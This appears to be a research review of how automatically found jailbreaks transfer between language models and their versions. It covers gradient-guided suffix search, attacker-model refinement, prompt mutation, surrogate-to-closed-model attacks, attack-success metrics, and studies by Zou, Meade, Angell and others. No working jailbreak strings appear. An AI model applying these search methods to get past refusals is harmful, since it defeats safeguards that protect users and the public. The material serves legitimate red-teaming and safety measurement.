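# Transfer of Automatically Discovered Safety Failures Across Language Models and Their Versions

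## What transfer means and how safety failures are found by search

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People can write jailbreaks by hand or use a program that generates candidate prompts, tries them on a model, and keeps or improves the ones that come closest to working. This search runs against one model or a small group of models. A jailbreak it finds transfers if it also works on a different model without further searching.

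Suppose a tester's search finds 100 prompts that break model A. How many also break model B, which another company built? How many still break A after its developer releases a new version? If nearly all of them do, one search can cover many models, and anyone who can study a freely available model can prepare attacks on a closed one. If hardly any do, every model and every version needs its own search, and the old prompts are a poor test of a new release.

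### Training, refusal and access

A language model gets most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training turns it into a chat model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes post-training as a series of supervised fine-tuning phases, where the model learns to imitate example replies, and preference optimization phases, where it learns to favour the replies that raters ranked higher.

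The safety portion of post-training teaches language models to refuse some requests, and it can be modest. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) post-trained 150 small models on a public mixture in which 110,800 of the 866,138 fine-tuning examples (about 13%) were safety data.

Two terms from their study also make the question about next year's A more precise. A pretraining run is one complete training of a base model from its initial weights. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus and the choices made in filtering, deduplicating and mixing it. Next year's A could be the old base model with new post-training, a new pretraining run on the same data recipe, or a completely new model, and the version number alone doesn't show which.

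A tester's access to a model matters as much as how the model was trained. When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download its parameters, run it privately, inspect its internal activations and compute gradients through it. Most commercial systems allow only black-box access, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes as the position of an attacker who can submit queries and observe the outputs but knows neither the architecture nor the training data. Testers can use transfer to get round this restriction by searching for failures on an open-weight surrogate and then trying the results on the closed target. NIST describes this method for classifiers and other predictive systems, where it was used before today's chatbots.

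### Three families of search

Surveys classify automated jailbreaking methods slightly differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists gradient-based optimization, genetic algorithms, and refinement by an attacking language model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) adds fuzzing, which in software testing means feeding a program many altered inputs. For questions about transfer, it helps to group the methods by what the searcher needs and what kind of prompt they produce.

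Gradient-guided token search requires access to the model's weights. The best-known version is from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The program attaches a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to estimate which single-token substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. It tests a batch of the promising substitutions, keeps the best, and repeats. The result is a token-level attack, usually an unreadable string. The search takes a lot of computation. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) lists powerful computing resources as a requirement, and Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, allowed up to 24 hours for each string.

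The search also returns a different string for each random seed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* to generate 100 distinct strings for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 for every model they studied. The tester's 100 prompts are therefore a sample from a much larger set of failures, and another search on the same model would return a different sample.

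The second family of methods uses another language model to write the prompts. In the simplest version, this attacker model writes many varied test prompts. In later versions, it revises each prompt based on the target's reply, sometimes pursuing several lines at once and dropping the unpromising ones. The searcher only needs to be able to send prompts, read the replies and score them automatically, without access to the target's weights. The result is normally a semantic attack, which is a readable prompt that works through its meaning, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or assigning the model a role.

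Mutation starts from existing prompts. Many known jailbreaks are templates with a slot for almost any request. One public collection that Chang and colleagues used pairs 300 harmful requests with 91 templates to make 1,212 prompts. A mutation program rewrites, shortens or recombines these kinds of prompts and keeps the variants that succeed. It can also work through black-box access, and the variants tend to be readable because the original prompts were.

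A gradient search fits its string to the exact parameters of the source model (the model being searched). A mutation search starts from wordings that have already worked elsewhere, so its output has been selected for generality. Even before running an experiment, one would expect failures found by the two methods to transfer differently, and a single "transfer rate of jailbreaks" would mix them together.

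### Transfer between requests and between models

Ball and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer. In intra-model transfer, a string optimized for one request also succeeds with a different request on the same model. In inter-model transfer, the string succeeds on a different model, with either the same request or a new one. A "universal" attack may be one that works across requests, across models, or both.

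Success varied considerably within single models. Some requests succeeded with many different strings, and some strings worked on many requests. A few strings failed on the request the search had built them for but succeeded on others, so a tester who discards every string that fails on its original request will lose some that work elsewhere.

Without a qualifier, transfer usually means transfer between models, where a tester takes a prompt found on model A and tries it on model B, the target model. The definition in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) adds a fixed criterion of success, such as a safety classifier or a human annotation. Both the criterion and the prompt must be the same for the two models. If the tester adjusts the prompt after seeing B's replies, the result is a new attack on B and shows little about what A and B have in common.

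### Attack success rate, ΔASR and carry-over

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful response under a given attack. A judge (a person, a rule, a classifier or another language model) decides which responses count as harmful, and the choice of judge can change the ASR substantially.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests, the success criteria and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable only if the probabilities behind them are. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, where the conclusion is worthless even though the arithmetic is correct. The conditions it lists include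 whether the attack is direct, with the search run on the system under test, or a transfer attack. If prompts found by searching on model A succeed on 80% of requests against A and 20% against B, B is not necessarily the safer model, because nobody has searched for B's own failures.

A high ASR can also flatter the attack, because some models answer harmful requests with no attack at all. Meade and colleagues found that Koala-7B, a model with only fine-tuning for safety, responded harmfully to 32% of the requests in one standard set when they simply asked. An attack with an ASR of 32% on that model would have achieved nothing. They therefore report the difference, ΔASR:

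ΔASR = ASR with the attack − ASR without the attack

They set negative values to zero, so a string that makes a model more cautious counts as having no effect.

Neither measure follows individual prompts from one model to the other. The carry-over rate does:

carry-over rate = prompts that break both models ÷ prompts that break the source model

This looks like a direct answer to the tester's question about B. On its own it is nearly uninterpretable, as an invented example shows.

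### Why carry-over needs a base rate

Suppose a tester tries the same 100 jailbreak prompts on models A and B. If 40 prompts break A, and 20 of those 40 also break B, the carry-over rate from A to B is 50%. Whether this rate indicates a connection between the models depends on how many of the 100 prompts break B. The table gives two possibilities.

| | B is easy to break | B is hard to break |
|---|---|---|
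| Prompts that break A | 40 | 40 |
| Prompts that break B | 50 | 25 |
| Prompts that break both | 20 | 20 |
| Carry-over rate, A to B | 20/40 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| B's break rate on the 60 prompts that A resists | 30/60 = 50% | 5/60 = 8% |
| Carry-over rate ÷ B's overall break rate | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If B breaks on half of all prompts, a 50% carry-over is the rate expected by chance, so knowing that a prompt broke A does not help predict whether it will break B. If B breaks on only a quarter of the list, the same 50% is twice the chance rate, and a prompt that broke A is about six times as likely to break B as one that did not. On a small list, a carry-over above the chance rate could still be luck. For example, if 24 of the 40 prompts that broke A also broke the version of B that fails on half the list, the carry-over would be 60%, only four prompts more than the 20 expected by chance.

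Carry-over also depends on direction. With the hard version of B, half of A's failures carry over to B, but 20 of B's 25 failures (80%) carry over to A. Dividing each rate by the receiving model's overall break rate gives 2.0 in both directions, so transfer can look asymmetric merely because one model is weaker. Ball and colleagues found that strings from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Strings also spread most freely from one request to another on Qwen, so some of that asymmetry probably reflects Qwen's general weakness. In the older literature on predictive models, one study that NIST cites likewise identifies the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main factors in transfer.

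A carry-over rate is best judged against how often prompts break a model overall. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 3,211 jailbreak prompts from each of their models, and counted a prompt as reliably breaking a model if the model failed to refuse in at least 90% of its responses. Between models trained on different data recipes, 58.7% of the prompts that reliably broke one model also reliably broke the other. Both models in a pair broke reliably on only 12.7% of all the prompts, and dividing that share by the carry-over rate implies an overall break rate of about 22%. The carry-over rate is therefore about 2.7 times what chance would give. All these models have a billion parameters and the same safety data, so the figure should not be assumed to hold for commercial systems.

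A carry-over rate of 100% is not a realistic ceiling either. Two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples reached 75.0%. Only one case out of 240,825 showed a large difference between them, with the prompt breaking one model at least nine times in ten and the other at most once in ten. The other 25% consists of prompts that fell just above the threshold on one model and somewhere below it on the other.

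The tester with 100 successful prompts cannot use them to compute B's overall break rate, because the search discarded every candidate that failed on A. The tester can instead send B the bare requests, which gives the baseline for ΔASR and shows what the prompts add. Sending B the rejected candidates from the same search shows whether success on A, rather than the general style of the prompts, predicts success on B. Ball and colleagues use a stricter filter in their maps of transfer, leaving out requests that the target answers without any added string.

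### Two views of a new model

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from experiments of this kind. On the shared-weakness view, safety-trained models have common weaknesses, so a search on any one of them finds failures that most of them share. This view goes back to Zou and colleagues, who reported that strings optimized on small open-weight models also worked on several commercial chatbots. On the model-specific view, most of what a search finds is specific to the model it ran on. Meade and colleagues made the leading case for this view after testing strings across 13 open models and finding inconsistent transfer, even between two sizes of Llama 2. Angell and colleagues take an intermediate position. They call transfer highly inconsistent but find that models with similar internal representations share more of their failures.

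The views lead to different predictions for model B and next year's version of A. If weaknesses are shared, the 100 prompts should break B well above its base rate, even though B's developer took nothing from A's developer, and they should keep breaking A next year unless its developer trains specifically against them. If failures are model-specific, most of the 100 prompts should fail on B, and the few that succeed should do so where B was already weak. Next year's A should keep its old failures only to the extent that it keeps its old training. On this view, a model's refusal of all 100 prompts is very little evidence that it is safe, because a new search might break it within hours.

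## The case that models share the same weaknesses

Language models may share weaknesses because developers train them on overlapping collections of web text. Two models may therefore learn to process prompts in much the same way, even if different developers built them. If so, the 100 prompts found by searching model A would point to a fault in how developers currently make models, rather than one specific to A.

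By 2014 researchers had found that an image altered to fool one classifier can also fool others. One explanation, which Zou and colleagues take from work by Ilyas and others in 2019, is that training images contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. On this account, any classifier that learns well will pick up those patterns, whatever its architecture, so an attacker who manipulates them fools all such classifiers. Transfer isn't guaranteed, however, and it proved much more limited in audio models.

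For language models, this research began with universal triggers, short strings that cause errors when added to many different inputs. Wallace and colleagues showed in 2019 that triggers found on the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, also worked on a version about three times the size. In early 2023, Jones and colleagues optimized three-token prompts to make GPT-2 produce toxic text, and roughly half of them also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. GPT-2 had no training to refuse anything, so neither result involved a jailbreak in today's sense, but both showed that a string tuned to one model's parameters could also affect another model.

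### How Zou and colleagues searched for shared failures

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the same idea to models with safety training. Their search had to minimize some number, and the obvious choice, the improbability of a complete harmful answer, had two drawbacks. A request can be answered in many ways, so requiring one particular answer makes the search unnecessarily hard. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a string that would work with any request.

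They therefore aimed only at the start of the reply, an affirmative opening that restates the request. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply this way:

loss(prompt) = −log p(affirmative opening | prompt)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If an opening has six tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the opening has a probability of about 0.016 and the loss is 4.2. Raising each token to 0.9 brings the probability to 0.53 and the loss down to 0.6. The loss covers only the opening, not the harmful content that follows. Zou and colleagues relied on the model generating each token based on the previous ones, so that a reply that begins by agreeing will probably continue by complying. They had the opening repeat the request because a string could easily get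 a bare word of agreement by diverting the model to some harmless task.

A string that minimizes this loss for one request on one model may exploit any accident of that model. To find something more general, they added up the losses:

total loss(string) = Σ over models Σ over requests [−log p(affirmative opening for the request | request + string)]

They used 25 requests. Two of their three strings came from searches on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, so the search objective had 50 terms, one for each request on each model. The third search added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model, for 100 terms. A token that works on all four models improves every term, while one that exploits a quirk of a single model improves at most 25 and may worsen the rest. The search started with one request and added the next only when the current string worked on the earlier ones.

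Results on a single model suggest that pooling finds something more general. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, strings tailored to individual requests succeeded on 56% of 100 requests, while one string optimized over 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. The two sets of requests differed, but one would still expect the tailored strings to succeed more often. Zou and colleagues also observed, anecdotally, that pooled searches tended to give strings with some recognizable structure, including fragments that resembled instructions about how to begin the reply, though other strings had much less structure. If part of a string works because of its meaning in English, it could work on any model that can process English.

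The summed loss also limits what the results can prove, because it selects for failures that several models share. If the strings transfer, shared failures exist and a search can find them, but a typical failure, found by an ordinary search on one model, may still not be shared. One hint of this comes from the four-model run, where success against closed models rose during the first half as the loss fell, then declined as the loss on the source models flattened out. Zou and colleagues read the decline as possible overfitting to the source models.

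### The transfer results of 2023

The best-known figure from the paper, 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna-7B, measures direct attacks, with a separate search on Vicuna for each request, rather than transfer. For transfer, the paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The results for each model are less uniform. The table shows the percentage of 388 test requests that succeeded.

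| What the tester sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and a plain instruction to begin affirmatively | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One string from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One string from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| The three strings joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
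| Success with any of the four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The 66% and 2.1% come from the last row, where the tester gets four attempts at each request and needs only one to succeed. The 84% matches neither GPT figure in that row, and another passage of the paper gives 87.9% and 53.6%. These discrepancies matter less than the difference between using one string and using several. A single string succeeded on 29% to 47% of requests to the two GPT models. On GPT-4, subtracting the 8% of requests that succeeded with no attack leaves a ΔASR of 26.5 percentage points for the better Vicuna string.

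The last row of the table pools attempts across four strings, which always raises the total. If successes were independent across the three strings whose GPT-4 rates the table lists separately (34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%), at least one of them would succeed on about 65% of requests. The observed rate is 46.9%, even with the fourth string included. The strings therefore succeeded largely on the same requests, presumably those that GPT-4 was least likely to refuse.

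PaLM-2's figures are also inflated relative to the others, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied, but took only one deterministic reply from the GPT and Claude models. The Claude figures may be too low, because a content filter in Claude's chat interface appeared to block some prompts before they reached the model.

Even after these discounts, the evidence for shared weaknesses is considerable. One string found using small open models made three large commercial models, from two companies, comply with about a third of requests that they almost always refused when asked plainly. The attackers had no access to the companies' training data or safety methods. Adding Guanaco to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. This is consistent with the idea that searching on a wider range of models finds more widely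 shared failures, but there was only one such string, so the gain could be partly luck. The strings also worked on open models with other architectures and vocabularies, with success rates close to 100% on several. On one of those, Pythia-12B, the plain instruction worked equally well, so the string added nothing. The rate was markedly lower on ChatGLM-6B.

Claude 2 is the main exception. Even with four attempts, the strings succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues emphasized that Claude 2 never complied with these requests without the strings, so the eight are real transfers. But to a tester, a model that resists 98% of the requests looks more like it has its own weaknesses than like it shares A's.

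These figures are out of date. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from March 2023, and Zou and colleagues shared their results with the companies before publication, expecting the published examples to stop working soon. In a seminar talk, Angell (2026) said that most current models recognize such strings and refuse, and that the strings transfer less well than the 2023 paper reported. Meade and colleagues had already tested open models and did not find consistent transfer. The 2023 results still show that the failures of unrelated models can overlap, though researchers disagree about why they did.

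### Did the GPT models fail because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT?

Zou and colleagues suggested that a string optimized on Vicuna might work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is partly a copy of it, which would make their result less general. Vicuna's developers trained it on responses collected from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation, and in image classification, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independently trained models. Claude 2 had no such relation to the source models, which would help to explain why it resisted the attack.

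If this is right, the high GPT figures reflect the GPT models' relation to Vicuna, and the tester can infer little from them about model B, whose developer took nothing from A's. However, the single-string results give the guess only modest support. The better Vicuna string succeeded on 34.3% of requests on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4 and 31.7% on PaLM-2. The rate on GPT-3.5, the model Vicuna learned from, should be clearly higher than the others, but it is not. PaLM-2 was given eight replies per request, so its true rate was probably lower, but GPT-4 was tested on the same terms as GPT-3.5. A defender of the guess could reply that OpenAI's two models probably resembled each other, and so both resembled Vicuna.

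Zou and colleagues proposed an experiment that would settle the question: distil Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and see whether strings from each copy work better on its original. In a partial test, they compared several source models and found that LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs gave the strings with the highest average success across a set of closed models. Because this result is an average over several targets, it doesn't show whether the strings worked especially well on Claude, as the guess predicts. Zou and colleagues also pointed out that the attacks had some success on Bard and Claude, though these models probably differed a good deal from Vicuna in design and training. They suspected that any language models trained on similar sources would show some transfer.

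In both explanations, failures transfer because models are similar, but the explanations differ in how similar the models must be. The 2023 experiments did not measure similarity, so they could not distinguish between the two.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues supplied such a measure in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* and compared it with transfer across many pairs of models. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the version with this title was accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They tested 20 open-weight models from three families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They used prompts from a public benchmark rather than searching for new failures. The benchmark applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts.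 They sampled ten responses to every prompt from every model, about two million in all, and a judge model scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

From the ten scores they calculated two quantities. The strength of a jailbreak is the mean score, and its success is the highest score:

strength = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₀) ÷ 10

success = max(score₁, score₂, …, score₁₀)

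A prompt's success is its highest score across attempts, and its strength is its average, so a prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a success of 0.9 but a strength of only 0.09. The researchers measured strength on the source model and success on the target, counting a success of at least 0.5 as a break. They were therefore testing whether a prompt that reliably breaks the source model can break the target at least occasionally.

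To compare the models themselves, they used 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, its internal activations. Angell and colleagues recorded the activations for the last token of each prompt at a point 80% of the way through the layers. These lists place every prompt at a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points of two models cannot be compared directly, because the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions and the axes of one have no counterpart in the other. It is possible to compare which prompts lie close together. For every prompt, they found the 100 nearest other prompts in each model, and then computed

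similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either model

A small invented case, with five prompts and only one nearest neighbour for each, shows how this works.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Make a cake | Make a cake |
| Make a cake | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Fix a Python error | Write a database query | Write a database query |
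| Write a database query | Fix a Python error | Plan a household budget |
| Plan a household budget | Bake bread | Write a database query |

Both models have the first three links. Each also has two links that the other lacks, so there are seven different links and the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Model A seems to group budgeting with household tasks, and model B with data handling.

Agreement on three links out of five gives a similarity of only 0.43 because the measure counts each disagreement twice, once for each model. The same applies in the real study, where the similarity rarely exceeded 0.5. At 0.5, two models share about 67 of a prompt's 100 neighbours. The largest Gemma model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from different companies, scored 0.28, or about 44 shared neighbours. Two models with randomly chosen neighbours would share about one.

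The measure comes from work on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a conjecture that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a common way of representing the world. If the conjecture holds, models should share more weaknesses as they improve, because their representations, including any flaws, should become more alike. Angell and colleagues chose harmless prompts because, with harmful ones, two models could score as similar just from having learned to refuse the same things.

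### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

For each pair, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts whether it breaks the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts no better than chance, and 1 means that every prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than every prompt that failed.

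This statistic avoids the base-rate problem of carry-over rates. A weak target breaks on more prompts, but that alone does not raise the AUROC, because it compares prompts that worked with prompts that didn't. However, it does not measure how many prompts transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts broke a target and they were the 50 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though more than 99% of the prompts had failed. In the seminar, Angell described the study's success rates as pretty low. A high AUROC therefore means that the prompts rank similarly on both models, which is weaker than the claim that most of A's failures also break B.

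For each of the 190 pairs among the 20 models, the study averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer. Prediction generally improved as the models' similarity on harmless prompts rose, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some pairs with low similarity also transferred well, so a plot of transfer against similarity looks more like a triangle than a line. Angell called the relation a "loose correlation". High similarity therefore looks close to sufficient for transfer, but is clearly not necessary.

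The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, where a straight line fits the points reasonably well. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The six models form 15 pairs, four of them within a family. Each model appears in five pairs, so one unusual model would affect a third of the points. The trend agrees with the Platonic hypothesis, but six models are too few to establish a general relationship between size and the strength of the effect.

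Angell and colleagues chose the layer at 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which may also make the fit look somewhat stronger than it is. Testing a new set of models with the depth fixed beforehand would be a cleaner test.

One plausible reason that dissimilar models share failures is that the 33 strategies in the list of prompts differ greatly in quality. The ICLR version reports that persona-style jailbreaks, which work through a role or a scenario, transferred far more often than prompts that disguise the request with a cipher. If personas work on most models and ciphers on few, a prompt's strength on one model will predict its success on almost any other, however different the models' representations are. Comparing only prompts that use the same strategy would remove this effect. The paper interprets the contrast as support for shared representations, because ordinary language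 draws on what models have in common and ciphers depend on peculiarities of each. Another possible explanation in some cases, which Angell mentioned in the seminar, is that a model doesn't understand a heavily disguised request and so has no harmful answer to give.

### A flaw in representations or a gap in safety training

The usual explanation for jailbreaks is that safety training has gaps. A model learns to refuse the kinds of harmful request it saw in post-training, and a jailbreak presents the request in a form that the training did not cover. This can also explain why jailbreaks transfer between models. If developers use similar safety data, their models will have similar gaps, and a prompt that exploits a gap in one model will also work on others.

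Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks transfer because of how models represent a prompt in its context. Their evidence comes from harmless instructions, such as recipe requests and programming questions, which should not trigger refusal. Pairs of models that agree more on these prompts also tend to agree more on which jailbreaks work. This connection would be unexpected if jailbreaks exploited only the particular gaps left by safety training. Angell and colleagues conclude that transferable jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, and that better safety training of the usual sort may not be enough. Their conclusion supports adding safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

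The inference is reasonable, but the correlation alone does not establish it. Models in the same family were more similar than models in different families, and as Angell noted, related models may share training data or have been trained on one another's outputs. They may well share safety data too. Of the 190 distinct pairs, 57 are within a family, and for those pairs similarity and shared training predict the same result. Angell acknowledged in the seminar that similarity might be a proxy for whatever drives transfer. General ability could also explain the correlation. Two large models may organize harmless prompts alike because both understand them well, and fail on the same elaborate scenarios because both can follow them. The pairs are also not independent. Each model appears in 19 of them, so the study's effective sample is closer to 20 models than to 190 pairs.

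A listener at the seminar objected that a Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after it will have almost identical internal representations, yet only the second will refuse harmful requests. Similarity on harmless prompts therefore can't guarantee that two models behave alike on harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, which makes finding a correlation with them more impressive. This reasonably answers the suspicion that the measure was chosen to produce a correlation, but it doesn't answer the counterexample. All 20 models in the study had received safety training, so it included no such pair. Its finding that failures never transfer poorly between highly similar models applies only to pairs in which both models have learned to refuse.

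Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer. They made one model more similar to another by training it to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, and found that transfer increased.

Independent work supports part of their account and complicates the rest. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, another ICLR 2026 paper, distinguishes attacks on the input, which models share, from attacks on a model's internal representations. Its earlier version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), proves that this distinction matters for transfer in a simple setting where two networks give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently.

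A still simpler example uses two networks with two internal units each. The first network outputs the value of its first unit. The second holds the same two values in the opposite order and outputs the value of its second unit. Their outputs are identical for every input, so any input that makes one fail makes the other fail too. But if an attacker directly adds 1 to the first unit of each network, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second's does not change. In the paper's experiments, language models showed the same pattern, with attacks applied directly to the representations jailbreaking the model under attack but failing to transfer to others. In models that accept images, such attacks did transfer when the two models' internal geometries were sufficiently aligned.

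That last result fits the claim that shared representations allow shared failures. But the jailbreaks in this report are text, which every model reads through its own input, and the example suggests another way that models could share failures on text. Two models could have learned to respond to prompts in similar ways, even if they compute their responses differently. The neighbour measure would not distinguish the two networks in the example, because reversing the order of the units leaves all the distances between prompts unchanged. It measures a looser similarity than the alignment that an internal attack requires. For the tester with 100 prompts, high similarity between A and B is therefore a good reason to expect transfer if both have had safety training, but low similarity gives little assurance that B is safe from A's failures.

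## The case that most discovered failures do not carry over

An ordinary search for failures on one model does not reward prompts for also working on other models. If most of the failures it finds depend on incidental details of that model's parameters, then failures that transfer are exceptions and need explaining.

Two large studies support this view. Meade and colleagues repeated the searches of Zou and colleagues and tried the resulting strings on 13 open models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues searched for jailbreak images for models that accept both pictures and text, and tested the images on more than 40 of these models.

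### Repeating the 2023 searches

Meade and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 search program with three of its combinations of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. They ran each search three times, producing nine strings in total, because a single good string may be luck.

The main comparison favoured the attack in one respect, because it used the same 25 requests for the search and for the targets. A string therefore had to work on a new model but not on new requests. The requests came from a set of 50 that other researchers had picked for variety because the original list was repetitive (25 of its requests mention bombs). Llama-Guard, an open classifier, classified the responses, whereas Zou and colleagues had looked for phrases typical of refusals. The targets included six models trained for safety with preference optimization, two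 each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families.

Strings from two of the three source combinations had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, however, the mean ΔASR was zero, meaning no gain in attack success rate over sending the bare requests. Because ΔASR is never negative, a zero mean shows that none of the nine strings produced a gain on any of these three models, in 225 attempts per model (25 requests for each string).

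These 225 attempts are weaker evidence than 225 independent trials, because all 25 attempts with one string depend on the same search. If one string in five could break Llama2-7B-Chat, nine searches would still fail to find such a string about 13% of the time. But Meade and colleagues later made 63 strings from 21 sources, and even the best outside source gave almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β. With nearly 60 strings from other models, they would probably have found a successful one even if only one in twenty worked.

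Faulty code does not explain the disagreement with the 2023 paper. The replication used the earlier setup, including its way of judging responses, and got results close to the originals on four open models. Strings transferred to GPT-3.5 again, but hardly to GPT-4. The replication gives little weight to the results on either commercial model, since OpenAI could have changed the models or added filters without announcing it. The GPT-4 result could mean that the earlier strings worked by luck, or that OpenAI had since made the model harder to attack.

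Luck seems to affect how well a discovered string works. Zou and colleagues reported that one string found on Llama2-7B-Chat succeeded on 84% of new requests to that model. In the replication, the best of three strings reached 59.7% and the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Results from the same method can therefore look like results from different methods if one paper reports its best string and another reports its average.

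Meade and colleagues claim that the search does not reliably (in most runs) find transferable strings, and that the strings it finds do not transfer consistently (to most other models). They do not claim that no transferable strings exist. These limits matter to a tester who wants to judge model B by model A's failures, because that judgment depends on how a typical string behaves. They may not matter to an attacker, who needs only one string that works on one valuable target.

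### Models that only imitate refusals

Most of the models that resisted the strings had been trained with preference optimization. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were easier to jailbreak. To study this difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three models from the base model behind Llama2-7B-Chat. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply to plain requests from five test sets.

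| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful replies, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Meta's post-training, with preference optimization | 0.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Imitating Llama2-7B-Chat's replies | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning on examples that a base model wrote from human guidelines | 4.8% |

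A tester who sent only plain requests could not tell the imitation model from its teacher, but a direct search for attacks quickly revealed the difference. The search reached high attack success on the three fine-tuned models within the first few steps, while on Llama2-7B-Chat it took much longer and succeeded less often. The imitation model had learned which requests to refuse, but not to keep refusing them under attack.

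Strings found on other models also worked more often on fine-tuned models, including Saferpaca and Koala. Meade and colleagues count a transferred increase in attack success rate (ΔASR) of about 20 points as substantial, since most strings raised it by 50 points or less even on the model they were found on. The model-specific view predicts the higher success on fine-tuned models, because strings can succeed where the target is already weak, even if it shares no particular flaw with the source.

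On all four fine-tuned models that the paper examines most closely, strings worked better on 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which the search had not covered. Fitting the strings too closely to the original requests therefore does not explain why they failed to transfer. A string could defeat one model's refusals quite generally and still have no effect on another model.

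The imitation model, DistilLlama2-7B, also bears on the guess that distillation explains why Vicuna's strings broke GPT-3.5. It is a distilled copy of the kind that Zou and colleagues proposed testing, and it even has the same base model as Llama2-7B-Chat. It was one of the 21 sources, and no outside source gave more than slight transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat. Three strings from one copy are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that imitation alone is not enough for strings to transfer. A copy can have weaknesses that its teacher's further training removed, and those will not transfer back.

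### Is preference optimization the cause?

Meade and colleagues trained some models themselves but used the rest as developers had released them, and these differed in many ways. The six preference-optimized models came from only three families. In the tests, Llama 2 and Starling also had a long system message (standing instructions placed before the user's prompt) that told them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna, Guanaco, MPT and Koala had only general instructions to be helpful or polite. OpenChat-3.5-7B had the safety message but no preference optimization for safety, and strings sometimes failed on it too. The message might therefore explain part of the contrast, including the failures on OpenChat, which preference optimization can't explain.

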